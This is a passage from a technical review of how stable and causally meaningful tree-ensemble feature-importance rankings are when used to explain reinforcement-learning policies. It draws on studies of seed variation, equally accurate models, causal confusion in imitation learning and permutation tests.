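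The comparison doesn't test whether the rankings change with the random seed or the training sample. Koirala and Fleming average their policies' performance across five seeds, but they report no such repeats for the rankings and don't say which type of feature importance they used. Refitting the models to resampled episodes would have helped show how much the rankings depend on the sample. Repeating the fits with new seeds would have added nothing if they trained XGBoost without row or column sampling.

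Koirala and Fleming regard the consistency of the ranking as useful for interpreting policies before people deploy them on real robots. It is encouraging that the foot joint stays first through such large changes. But they also measured the distance between the policies' actions on the expert data, and they point out that the two methods can learn different policies from the same log. Agents that act differently can evidently have the same two top-ranked features, so this overlap is poor evidence that agents act alike.

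The foot joint may also rank high simply because of how the importances are summed. Hopper's action consists of three torques, and summing importances over several outputs gives the most weight to the output that varies most. If the foot torque varies most in both logs and the four rankings add up the gains in this way, variables that predict the foot torque will come first in all four, regardless of how well the controller walks. Separate rankings for the three torques would show whether this is the cause.

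### Seeds and samples in studies of other data

Better measurements of stability come from football matches, medical records and public benchmark tables, none of which involve agents. These measurements are a guide to how forests behave, but not to how stable the ranking for a particular policy will be.

Tsai and colleagues trained models on matches from the top five European leagues to predict a match's goal difference from 17 counts of events such as shots, passes and tackles. They fitted each model with five seeds, ranked the events by average SHAP value and computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings for every pair of seeds. They did this for held-out matches from the same leagues and for 17 matches played by one Taiwanese university team.

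| | Professional leagues | University team |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, agreement between seeds | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Neural network, agreement between seeds | 0.909 | 0.231 |
| Forest, agreement between SHAP and a second method | 0.932 | 0.420 |
| Neural network, agreement between SHAP and a second method | 0.826 | 0.323 |

With 17 variables, a correlation of 0.990 corresponds to about four swaps between neighbouring variables in the ranking. The forest's ranking is therefore very stable when the seed changes, though the correlation could be this high even if the first and second events traded places in every run.

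The neural network was about as accurate as the forest on professional matches, with an average error of 1.18 goals compared with the forest's 1.20. But on university matches, which were not in either model's training data, the network's rankings from different seeds had little in common. Networks that give similar results on the kind of data they were trained on can still differ on other kinds, and the same could happen to an agent's network in states that did not occur during training.

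The forest's 0.988 may be less impressive than it looks for a related reason. A tree's prediction stays constant beyond its outermost thresholds, so forests trained with different seeds tend to behave alike outside their training data, whether or not their predictions there are correct.

The second method in the table moves one event count at a time towards a fixed target, one standard deviation above or below the professional average, and measures how much the prediction changes. On university matches, the forest's rankings from the two methods correlated at only 0.420, and that figure barely varied between seeds. Each method reproduced its own ranking across seeds, so a researcher who compared only seeds would not have seen that the methods disagreed.

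Tsai and colleagues suggest that such instability reflects a real lack of structure in university football. With 17 matches from one team, it is hard to tell whether the instability comes from that or from applying a model to unfamiliar data.

Importances computed from a forest's own splits can be less stable. Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results*, fitted random forests to nine datasets, most of them with two different seeds. On breast-cancer data with 683 rows, they trained on 80% of the rows and tested on the rest. Cell size ranked first with both seeds, but the next four variables changed places considerably. When they divided the data into training and test rows in other ways, bare nuclei ranked first instead.

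Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. In the same study, Vos and colleagues reran the published code of an earlier project that predicted how patients with schizophrenia respond to treatment, changing only the random seeds. Overall balanced accuracy was 0.735, compared with 0.737 in the original, although results for some groups of patients shifted substantially.

Their remedy is to train the forest up to 400 times per patient with different seeds, record the top variables each time it predicts that patient correctly, and keep the sets that occur most often. On the breast-cancer data, the result stabilised within 256 repeats. However, it summarises many models rather than describing any one of them. Leaving out the wrong predictions also makes the variables that cause them less likely to appear.

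Oh compared the effects of seeds and samples directly. The experiment concerned a search that builds up a set of variables one at a time. At each step, the program fits a small forest of 40 trees for every candidate and scores how much adding that candidate would improve the predictions. Oh repeated the scoring 20 times with new seeds only, and 20 times with random subsamples containing 80% of the rows, on six datasets and at four stages of the search. Two of the scoring rules gave these averages:

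| | New seed | 80% subsample |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated gain, Spearman correlation | 0.617 | 0.606 |
| Truncated gain, overlap of the top five | 0.509 | 0.423 |
| Net gain, Spearman correlation | 0.511 | 0.538 |
| Net gain, overlap of the top five | 0.446 | 0.383 |

The net gain is the average change in the probability that the forest gives to the right answer. Oh's truncated gain counts only the increases. Changing the seed altered the ranking about as much as removing a fifth of the data, as measured by Spearman's correlation. Removing data changed the top five features more than changing the seed did, which is a good reason to report both the correlation and the change in the top five.

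Most of the seed's effect probably comes from the size of the forests. In a forest of 40 trees, only about 15 can predict a given row without having trained on it. When Oh increased the number of trees from 40 to 160, the stability index of the selected variables rose by 0.105, while the accuracy of models trained on them hardly changed. Halving the number to 20 lowered the index by 0.061. Shallower trees raised it slightly, and deeper ones lowered it.

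These scores are computed during a search, not taken from a finished forest. For finished forests, Oh also measured the stability of importances by ranking variables on five overlapping training sets from each dataset. Impurity importance had an average stability index of 0.853 on one collection of 26 datasets and 0.739 on another of 24. For top-10 lists drawn from 30 variables, 0.853 means that two lists share about nine variables. Any two training sets have three quarters of their rows in common, so lists from entirely new data would probably agree less.

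A score for a single row is a different quantity and needs a separate check. In Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025), in *Local MDI+*, the test was to fit five random forests with different seeds to each of 12 datasets, find the top variables for every row, and count how many different variables appeared in the five lists. Fewer means more stable. The study introduces a row-by-row version of MDI+, the regression-based score developed by Agarwal and colleagues, and compares it with three existing methods. With at least five rows per leaf, their average places for stability, counting the top 10% of variables, were:

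| Method | Average place (1 is most stable) |
|---|---|
| Local MDI+ | 1.17 |
| SHAP values for trees | 2.42 |
| LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions for altered copies of a row | 2.92 |
| Local impurity importance, which adds up the impurity reductions along a row's path | 3.58 |

Local impurity importance came last, which matters for agents because Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues also described their scores for individual states as impurity decreases. If they used something like the local version, results such as the high score for the cart's position at the start of an episode are worth checking against their other trained forests. The problem could be small, since the methods' average places don't show how large the differences between them are.

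Liang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. Scoring with rows that a tree had not trained on improved the average place only from 3.08 to 2.75. Adding the original variables as linear terms improved it to 1.33, probably because those terms are the same in every forest. Some of the stability therefore comes from the added regression, not the forest, which makes the improvement less useful for explaining how a particular forest chooses actions than it appears from the table.

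### Training the agent again

Henderson and colleagues, cited by Vos and colleagues, found that in deep reinforcement learning the choice of seeds for the agent could as much as double an algorithm's estimated performance. Agents that differ that much in skill will visit different states, so rankings fitted to their logs could differ too. The result concerns performance, not feature importance, so it doesn't show how much the rankings would differ.

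*Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf, 2022) describes four agents that learned to steer a simple model of the climate and the economy towards renewable energy. Wolf found that economic growth was a significant variable in the agents' choice of policies. The agents used different learning algorithms, some estimating the value of each action and others training a policy alongside an estimate of future reward. A difference between two such agents could come from the algorithm or from chance in a single training run, and separating the two requires several runs of each algorithm. The agents were also neural networks, so the finding is about what trained agents rely on, not about the stability of a tree ensemble's importances.

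Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues trained each type of ensemble five times, which gave them most of what a direct test needs, but they ranked features for only one ensemble per task. Ranking all five would have shown whether angular velocity comes first in every CartPole forest, and whether height still ranks first in the Lunar Lander forests that land more often.

When the ensemble is a surrogate for the agent, the test covers both retraining the agent and refitting the ensemble. Suppose a researcher trains five agents with different seeds, records the same number of episodes from each, and fits five ensembles to resampled episodes from each agent. If the rankings correlate at 0.95 between ensembles fitted to the same agent and at 0.60 between ensembles fitted to different agents, refitting explains little of the variation, and the agents differ in what they do or in which states they visit.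 Having all five agents act in a common set of states would rule out differences in the states visited. If the correlation is 0.60 in both cases, the tree model can't be used to compare the agents.

One ranking per agent is not enough to distinguish these cases. For example, INTERPRETER's tree and Koirala and Fleming's ensembles rank Hopper's variables differently, but neither paper reports the repeated fits that would show how much a ranking changes from refitting alone.

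### Equally accurate models

Refitting with new seeds or samples covers only the models that one training program tends to produce, and many other models may predict the log just as well. In the invented CartPole log, a tree that tests only the angle is right in 95% of rows, and so is a tree that tests only the angular velocity. Angle gets 100% of the importance in the first tree and none in the second.

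Fisher, Rudin and Dominici turned this into a measure in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2019). They consider every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one's. They measure how much shuffling a variable's values increases each model's error, and report the lowest and highest results. Shuffling the angle would lower the angle-only tree's accuracy by about 45 percentage points, to chance level, and leave the velocity-only tree's unchanged, so the range for angle is at least 0 to 45 points. If the low end of a variable's range is well above zero, every good model of that type relies on the variable, while a low end of zero means at least one good model does without it.

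The set of good models can change with the data, as it does when we delete one row of the invented log and accept only models with the smallest possible error. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2023) therefore repeat the calculation on many resampled versions of the data and report how the importances are distributed across both good models and samples. Their method, the Rashomon Importance Distribution, uses small decision trees, for which a program can list all the good ones. Nobody can list every good ensemble of 100 deep trees, so for policies like those of Koirala and Fleming, the range of importances has to come from a simpler type of model or a limited search.

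How much a change in the ranking matters depends on what the ranking is for. If an ensemble controls a robot, someone inspecting that robot doesn't need to know whether another ensemble would have ranked the variables differently, because the importances describe the splits of the ensemble in use. But if the ensemble is a surrogate, or the log comes from an unknown controller, then equally accurate models are competing explanations of the same agent. Choosing one because the software produced it first is arbitrary, even if the software produces the same one first every time.

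### Stable but wrong

Retraining can reveal only errors that vary between runs. A forest's bias toward variables with many possible split points will go undetected, as will the effect of an episode number left in the log by mistake, because both are the same in every run.

On the collection of 26 datasets in Oh's benchmark, the more stable importance ranking didn't find more useful variables. Impurity importance had a stability index of 0.853, while permutation importance, which shuffles a variable and measures the loss of accuracy, had 0.518. Yet models trained on the variables that each method ranked highest had practically the same average AUC, 0.8620 and 0.8619. Impurity importance may be more stable partly because it favours the same kinds of variable in every fold, although its scores are also less noisy.

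A ranking can be both stable and correct. Oh also ran tests on artificial data with ten informative variables among 50. When one class was 20 times as common as the other, truncated gain found an average of 9.4 of the ten, compared with 7.8 for net gain, and was the most stable of the scoring rules tested. Most of the error there was random, so a method that reduced it was both more stable and more accurate. Oh could establish this only because the informative variables were known in advance, and Overschie recommends testing ranking methods on artificial data for the same reason.

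When the error is systematic, more repetition makes matters worse because it increases confidence in a ranking that is still wrong. Li and colleagues, for example, got almost reversed rankings from deep forests. Averaging over 400 seeds or growing ten times as many trees would make those rankings more repeatable but would not correct them.

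## Does the ranking show what causes the agent's actions?

A ranking can stay the same under every kind of retraining, have no noise variables near the top, and still be wrong about causes. A variable has a causal effect on an agent's action if changing its value, with the agent's other inputs held fixed, changes the action or, if the agent acts partly at random, the probabilities of its actions. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2025) similarly describes good explanations in general as pointing to "difference-makers", the factors that would change the result if someone intervened on them.

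The effect of changing one of the agent's inputs is easy to confuse with the effect of moving the actual pole, or with a difference between rows in a log. For the agent whose action is 2 × angle + velocity, raising the angle input by 1 while velocity stays fixed raises the action by 2. If someone tilts the actual pole by 1, the pole also falls faster, so velocity might rise by 0.5 before the agent next acts, and the action would rise by 2.5. If the agent is good at catching the pole, a pole that leans further is often already swinging back. Rows in the log with an angle 1 higher might then have a velocity 3 lower, and their action would be 1 lower.

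| Comparison | What happens to velocity | Change in action |
|---|---|---|
| Set the angle input 1 higher | Stays fixed | +2 |
| Tilt the pole by 1 | Responds, rising by 0.5 | +2.5 |
| Compare rows whose angles differ by 1 | Happens to be 3 lower | −1 |

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, call the first quantity a controlled direct effect and the second a total effect. The third is only a prediction. They found a similar reversal in data on Boston house prices. Prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but when a random forest's other inputs are held fixed, its predicted price falls with distance, and most of the fall occurs very close to the centres. They explain the reversal by suggesting that people will pay to live near work, but central districts have disadvantages such as crime.

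Zhao and Hastie also distinguish three meanings of "importance": how much a variable moves the model's output, how much it contributes to predictive accuracy, and how intervening on it would affect the real outcome. They put impurity importance under the second meaning, and gain belongs there too.

### When the ensemble is the policy

If the ensemble picks the actions, part of the causal question is easy to answer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the world outside. They distinguish a feature's true value from the number fed to the algorithm. In CartPole, the pole's angle and the number the policy receives are normally the same, but a tester can change the number without moving the pole. The tester can then attribute any change in the action to that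 number without knowing any physics.

Gain does not measure how strongly a feature affects the agent's actions. Angle's importance fell from 80% to 20% when the example agent kept its angle close to zero, even though its policy had not changed.

Duplicate inputs add a complication, because each can be a cause of the agent's action even though they always change together in practice. Suppose a forest receives a pole's angle in both degrees and radians, and half its trees use degrees while the other half use radians. Changing only the number in degrees moves the forest's average prediction about half as far as changing both numbers.

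To summarise an input's effect over many states, we have to decide which values the other inputs should take. Janzing and colleagues argue for

E[Y | do(X = x)] = E[f(x, Z)]

Here f is the model, Y is its output, X is the input being set and Z is all the other inputs. The notation do(X = x), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets X to x. The average on the right uses the values of Z from the whole dataset. Averaging only over the values of Z that occur with x would bring back the correlations that an intervention breaks.

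Their example is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns the first input and ignores the second. In the data the two inputs are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above the average. If we average over matching rows only, knowing that the second input is 1 means we also know the first is 1, so the expected output rises by 1/2. SHAP values average over both orders in which we could reveal the inputs, so each input gets 1/4. If we instead average over the whole dataset, the first input gets 1/2 and the unused one gets 0.

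Beechey and colleagues describe both kinds of average as common. Depending on which one is used, a SHAP chart of a tree policy can therefore credit an input that the policy never reads. This particular error cannot occur with gain for a tree policy, because an input that no split uses has zero gain.

Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests, in which averaging over the whole dataset came closer to the true contributions than the other method did. But they used linear models and defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is exactly what averaging over the whole dataset gives for a linear model. The tests show how far the other method departs from that number, but they don't establish which quantity people should want.

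*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) argues that holding the other inputs fixed is unrealistic, because changing one feature may change another. It defines SHAP-like values for a feature's total effect on the prediction and splits them into direct and indirect effects. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) draws direct and indirect effects as separate curves. It also proves that the widely used partial dependence plot, which shows a model's average output as one input varies, shows only direct effects.

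A gain ranking gives neither the direct effect of a feature on the agent's actions nor its total effect. To predict how a policy would react to a faulty angle sensor, an engineer needs the direct effect, because the fault changes the reading but not the pole itself. Predicting how a robot would react to a shove requires the total effect, which can be found only with a simulator or a causal model of the robot's surroundings.

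### When the ensemble is fitted to a log

A surrogate's inputs cause the surrogate's output, but they may have no effect on the agent. For example, a tree fitted to a log of the two-input model above could split on the unused input, which would then fully determine the tree's output without affecting the model's.

A high rank can mislead about the agent in several ways, which a program that controls the heating in a house can illustrate.

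A tree can split on a proxy for the variable that causes an action. Suppose a program switches on a boiler when its own sensor reads below 18°C. The log contains that reading rounded to the nearest 5 degrees, along with the reading of a second thermometer on the same wall, accurate to a tenth of a degree. A tree trained on the log splits on the second thermometer because its readings separate "on" from "off" more cleanly. But the program never reads that thermometer, so warming it by hand would not switch off the boiler.

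A feature can rank first because it shares a cause with the agent's action. For example, a heating program ignores temperature and runs the boiler from six to eight every morning, and the residents get up at six and turn on the lights. If the log records the light level but not the time, light ranks first, even though turning on the lights at midnight would not start the boiler. The time of day causes both the lights and the boiler to come on, but no reweighting of the importances can reveal this because the time isn't in the log.

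A feature can rank high because it is an effect of the action. If the log also contained the boiler's gas flow, averaged over the minute after each decision, that feature would separate "on" from "off" perfectly and get all the importance, but the boiler burns gas because the program switched it on. In a similar example from Zhao and Hastie, grades can be used to estimate how many hours a student worked, but the hours don't change if a teacher adds a few points to the grade.

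Common causes are also a problem in imitation. In an example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, but the system learning from the driver can't observe that light, so copying how often the driver takes each action doesn't guarantee that it will drive as well. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) considers an expert who responds to hidden circumstances that also affect the recorded measurements. Predicting the expert's action from those measurements doesn't show how the action would change if someone set the state to a new value.

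A log that combines data from several controllers can have a hidden common cause even if it includes everything each controller observed. Suppose one controller keeps the cart on the left and pushes gently, while another keeps it on the right and pushes hard. The cart's position will predict the strength of the push although neither controller responds to position. The common cause is which controller was acting, and adding that as a column would solve the problem.

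A programmer can easily record an effect as if it were an input. If a program stores each action next to the state that follows it instead of the one the agent acted on, the table contains effects of the action, such as the change in the cart's velocity after a push. Checking which time step each column comes from can catch this mistake, but it may miss proxies and common causes because their timestamps can be correct.

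Some effects of the action are in the table on purpose. In Koirala and Fleming's return-conditioned method, for example, the return-to-go depends partly on the action recorded in the same row. If it ranked high, this would not mean that the recorded controller was aiming for a certain reward, because the return-to-go is partly an effect of that controller's action. But the new policy takes the return-to-go as an input, so changing it can change the new policy's action.

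A variable can rank high even when it is unrelated to the action. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a diabetes test in which patients ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Blood glucose rises with both diabetes and the carbohydrates eaten, so a high reading after a large breakfast is weaker evidence of diabetes. Carbohydrate intake therefore helps interpret the reading, and ordinary SHAP values associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes, even though breakfast and diabetes are independent in this example. The paper's proposed correction uses a diagram of the causes and gives breakfast no importance.

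The same thing can happen with an agent's log. Suppose an agent's action equals the pole's angle, which is −1 or +1. The log contains a sensor reading equal to the angle plus vibration, and a separate measurement of the vibration, which is also −1 or +1. All four combinations are equally common. When the reading is 2 or −2, the angle is certain, but when it is 0, a tree can determine the angle only by also using the vibration. Vibration has no effect on the agent and no correlation with its actions, yet it gets 50% or 17% of the total gain, depending on how the software breaks a tie between two splits.

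### Models that copy the previous action

The most studied version of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the light predicts braking very well. A model that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is already on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well but fails to start braking when it drives. The same kind of model trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the road, and it drives better.

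A false cue usually does little harm if it is as reliable in use as it was in training. But once the model is driving, its own actions determine whether the light is on, so the relationship in the log no longer holds. Testing on more of the expert's recordings can't reveal this, because the relationship still holds in them.

De Haan and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings of an expert playing MountainCar (where a car must build up speed to climb a hill), Hopper and three Atari games. One version of each network received the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the Atari games as a symbol on the screen. The other version received random noise instead or, in the Atari games, the unchanged image. Both versions had the same design and training recordings.

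All the networks predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error. As the number of recordings grew, the networks that were not given the previous action approached the expert's rewards. The networks that were given it needed many more recordings to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the previous action had lower prediction error than the other network but earned less reward.

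They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues, who trained models in a realistic video game with and without the car's recent path as an input:

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

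The spreads are wide, especially for collisions, but the model that predicted better drove worse on every measure.

None of these experiments ranked features or used trees, but an invented log can illustrate what a ranking would look like. An expert pushes left or right depending on a signal that rarely changes sides, so 95% of its pushes repeat the previous one. The log covers 2,000 steps, half with left pushes and half with right. For each step, it records the previous push and a reading of the signal, and the reading is wrong at random in 10% of the steps.

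Splitting on the previous push lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.095, while splitting on the reading would lower it only to 0.18. The software therefore splits on the previous push first and then splits both groups on the reading, which lowers the impurity to about 0.071. The previous push gets 94% of the importance and the reading 6%, although the expert responds only to the signal.

Suppose we now let the tree act, always taking the more probable push. The expert's previous push was to the right in 1,000 steps, and in 140 of those the reading pointed left. The expert pushed right in 95 of the 140 and left in 45, so the tree pushes right even when the reading points left. By symmetry, it also repeats every left push. The tree matches 95% of the expert's actions, but once it is in control it never changes direction.

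The ranking therefore describes the tree fairly well, since the tree does depend on its previous push, but it describes the expert incorrectly. Even for the tree it is imperfect, because it assigns 6% of the importance to the reading, although the reading never changes the action.

To repair their networks, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network with randomly chosen inputs hidden, so that it could act on any of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs. They then tried different subsets in the simulation and used the rewards to choose which inputs to keep. In MountainCar and Hopper, they identified the true causes within tens of episodes. They also asked the expert what it would do in selected states, which helped in those two tasks but not in the Atari games. In both approaches, the missing information came from new experiments rather than the original recordings.

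### Later work on copying

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies models that receive several past observations and can infer the previous action from them, even when it isn't an input. The false cue is known in advance, so the method can suppress it without interacting with the simulation during training. For an importance ranking, removing the previous action from the table may not be enough, because past positions or velocities can reveal it. The importance may then spread over several variables that all look reasonable.

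Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, decide which inputs to hide by choosing the states in which episodes start, which experimenters can usually do. Their method doesn't need rewards or further questions to the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert, and they apply it to CartPole and to Reacher, a simulated arm.

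*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this problem latching, because the model latches on to the history of its own actions. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), a study of driving software, describes two remedies: hiding the vehicle's past positions in half the training examples, and penalising models that retain information about past actions. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to direct a model's attention to the relevant parts of an image. The paper says this method isn't designed to stop models from copying past actions, a problem that is worst when an expert's actions change slowly.

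*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) directly measured the effect of copying in a drone experiment. Lee trained a neural network on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through simulated forests. On held-out frames, the median error of the network's first velocity command was 0.02 m/s, but the network failed all 60 test missions. Lee then replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame. Replacing the previous command changed the network's new command by a median of 0.85 m/s, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01 m/s.

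When Lee withheld the last command, the network relied on the drone's measured velocity instead. Training on states the network had reached, labelled with what the expert would do there, raised the success rate to 21.1%, but further rounds didn't improve it. The networks still copied the last command on expert frames. These are simulation results from a company preprint with one training run per method, so the exact success rates are uncertain. The evidence for copying is stronger, because the last command had a much larger effect than the image or the goal.

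If someone had fitted a boosted-tree model to those flights, the previous command would almost certainly have ranked first, since it was usually within about 0.02 m/s of the next one. A reader might have concluded that the expert flies by adjusting its previous command and pays little attention to trees.

### When can a fitted model support a causal claim?

Zhao and Hastie show that a predictive model can sometimes support conclusions about causes. They noticed that the formula for Friedman's partial dependence plot is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a formula for estimating a causal effect from observations. Both average the prediction at a chosen value of one variable over the other variables' values in the whole dataset. The plot therefore shows the variable's total effect on the real outcome if those other variables meet two conditions, known together as the back-door criterion:

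- The variable of interest does not cause any of them.
- They block every path that connects the variable to the outcome through an arrow pointing into the variable, such as a path from a common cause.

To interpret a model causally, Zhao and Hastie require that it predict well, that the analyst know enough about the subject to draw a causal diagram, and that a tool display the fitted relationship. Good prediction alone is not enough. They cite a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Those patients did better because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model's predictions to decide who could go home, patients with asthma might have died.

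The conditions are easier to meet for some agents than for people. If the agent is a program, its designers know exactly which inputs it receives. Suppose the log contains all of them, recorded before each action, and any randomness in the agent's choices is independent of everything else. A hidden common cause can then affect the action only through the recorded inputs. If a surrogate matches the agent closely across all combinations of input values, changing one of its inputs while holding the others fixed gives a good estimate of that input's direct effect on the agent's action.

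CartPole agents that see only the four state variables can meet these conditions, but a log of human driving usually can't, because nobody knows everything the driver noticed.

Even if the log records every input, it must also contain enough variety. In Pong, the opponent's position almost always matches the ball's, so few rows show what the agent would do if the two positions differed. Similarly, the last command of Lee's drone was nearly always close to its next one. A surrogate has little data on the exceptions, so another model with the same accuracy may predict different actions for them.

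The estimate comes from the fitted function, not from the ranking, which omits directions and thresholds. Partial dependence plots do show directions and thresholds, but Zhao and Hastie regard even these plots as suggesting causal hypotheses that a more carefully designed study should verify.

### A benchmark with known causes

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests how well rankings lead to correct hypotheses when the true causes are known. It does not involve agents. Its 15 tasks use variables from public datasets on subjects such as health, finance and education, but the researchers generated new rows from their own causal models. Each table has 53 to 65 variables, 1 to 10 million rows and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a customer leaves. The researchers planted 351 mechanisms across the tasks, including thresholds, effects limited to one group and effects that reverse direction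 when another variable changes. They also added decoys, which correlate with real causes because they share a cause with them, but don't affect the outcome.

The systems under test are given only the table. To check a hypothesis, the evaluator sets the relevant variables in the hidden causal model, regenerates everything they affect and measures the change in the outcome across 60,000 paired samples. A hypothesis counts as correct only if its form, direction and conditions are right and the effect size it claims is within 10% of the measured one.

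One of the systems fits XGBoost and gives a language model the ranked feature importances, summaries of the variables and 1,000 sample rows, which the language model uses to write hypotheses. Another system gives the language model similar information without the ranking. Precision is the share of a system's hypotheses that were correct, and recall is the share of planted mechanisms that the system found. F1 combines precision and recall.

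| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking variables by correlation | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Language model without the XGBoost ranking | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Language model with the XGBoost ranking | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Claude Code, which can analyse the full table | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| HypAgent, the study's own method | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Four out of five hypotheses based on the XGBoost ranking were wrong. The share of top-ranked variables that were decoys may be smaller, because a hypothesis can name the right variable and still be wrong about the size or conditions of its effect. Of the 172 mechanisms that HypAgent missed, it overlooked the variable in only 53. In the other 119, it identified a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong. The study doesn't give this breakdown for the XGBoost system, but a ranking contains no information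 about form, so similar errors seem likely.

The ranking also helped less than the overall scores indicate. When the study limited every system to the same number of hypotheses, the XGBoost system's recall was similar to that of the other language-model systems. The study attributes the XGBoost system's higher overall recall to its larger number of hypotheses. The language model may also have guessed some mechanisms from the variables' names, since another model from the same company had originally proposed those mechanisms.

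### Choosing what to test first

A ranking is most useful for deciding which inputs to test first. The order matters little for a policy with four inputs, because a researcher can test them all, but it matters when there are 60 inputs or when tests require a real robot. If an input strongly affects the action and varies a lot in the log, an accurate ensemble will usually have to split on it or on something closely related to it.

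A variable ranked near the top is also worth testing early even if it turns out not to cause the agent's actions. In the log that included the previous push, the top variable had no effect on the expert but completely determined the actions of the tree trained to replace it. Testing that variable first would have revealed both facts before the tree was used to control anything. An unexpectedly low rank can also prompt a useful check, as the missing divers in Seaquest show.

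The benchmark gives this defence only modest support, since the ranking didn't clearly help once every system could propose the same number of hypotheses. But the systems had to describe each mechanism in full, which is much harder than picking variables to test. A fairer test would compare how many interventions a researcher needs to find all the inputs that affect an agent when working down the ranking and when choosing inputs in random order.

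A low rank is a poor reason not to test a variable at all. A variable can affect the agent's actions and still rank low because it shares its splits with a near-copy, matters only in rare states, or stays almost constant under the agent's control. A researcher who can run only a limited number of tests could therefore start with the top-ranked variables, then use some of the remaining tests on low-ranked variables, including those the agent's designers expect to matter and a few chosen at random. If several of the randomly chosen variables change the action, the ranking is a poor guide to what causes that agent's actions.

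## Which tests can check the ranking?

Researchers can check a ranking in several ways. The tests answer different questions, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong.

| Test | Question | Extra work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much worse does the model predict after we shuffle a variable? | New predictions, no training | Shuffling can create impossible states |
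| Conditional permutation | Does the variable add anything the other inputs lack? | A model of each variable given the others | Near-copies all score close to zero |
| SHAP values | How much does each input contribute to one output? | Many calculations per state | The answer depends on what replaces the hidden inputs |
| Removal and retraining | Can a new model or agent manage without the variable? | At least one training run per removal | The new agent may work differently from the old one |
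| Changing an input in the running agent | Does this agent act differently or earn less? | Extra policy calls or whole episodes | The agent may never meet the altered inputs in practice |

### Permutation importance

To compute permutation importance, a researcher scores the model's predictions on held-out rows, shuffles one variable's column and scores them again:

importance = score before shuffling − score after shuffling

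*Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) calls permutation importance a more reliable alternative to impurity importance because it measures predictive performance. For a surrogate, the score can be its accuracy in predicting the agent's recorded actions. If the ensemble is itself the policy, the researcher can count how often shuffling a variable changes its action. With 11 variables and 10 shuffles of each, the test takes 110 passes through the data and no retraining.

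Permutation importance can be high for a variable that has zero gain. In the earlier example, an agent pushed right if angle and velocity had the same sign, and the variable the tree tested first had zero gain. Shuffling either variable lowers that tree's accuracy from 100% to about 50%, so both get the same permutation importance.

Permutation importance still depends on the state distribution. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, prove that in a linear model fitted by least squares, a variable's expected importance is 2 × its squared coefficient × the sum of its squared deviations from its mean. For the agent whose action is 2 × angle + velocity, importance per row is 8 for angle and 2 for velocity when both are ±1. If the agent keeps the angle at ±0.25, angle's importance falls to 0.5 and velocity's stays at 2. Angle's share of the total therefore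 falls from 80% to 20%, as it did for total gain.

When inputs are correlated, shuffling one of them can also create impossible states. In Pendulum, the agent observes the cosine and sine of one angle. Shuffling only the sine can pair a cosine of 1 with a sine of 1, which is impossible for any angle. The ensemble still returns an action, but it comes from leaves fitted to other states. Similarly, one variable in the telescope study is a density computed from an image's size, width and length. Shuffling only the width produces rows where the density no longer matches the width.

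Shuffling can also understate the importance of a duplicated feature. If half of a forest's trees use the angle in degrees and the other half use it in radians, each copy has a coefficient of 1 instead of 2, so its importance is 2 instead of 8, the same as velocity's. Shuffling both copies together, in the same order, brings the angle's importance back to 8.

A variable can score high without being correlated with the action. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives examples of variables that are unrelated to the outcome on their own but have positive permutation importance because they help when combined with others. The vibration measurement in the earlier sensor example is such a variable.

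### Conditional permutation

One way to avoid impossible states is to shuffle a variable only within groups of rows that have similar values for the other inputs. This becomes difficult with many inputs. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that each group must then cover a wide range of values to contain enough rows, which can bring back the unrealistic combinations.

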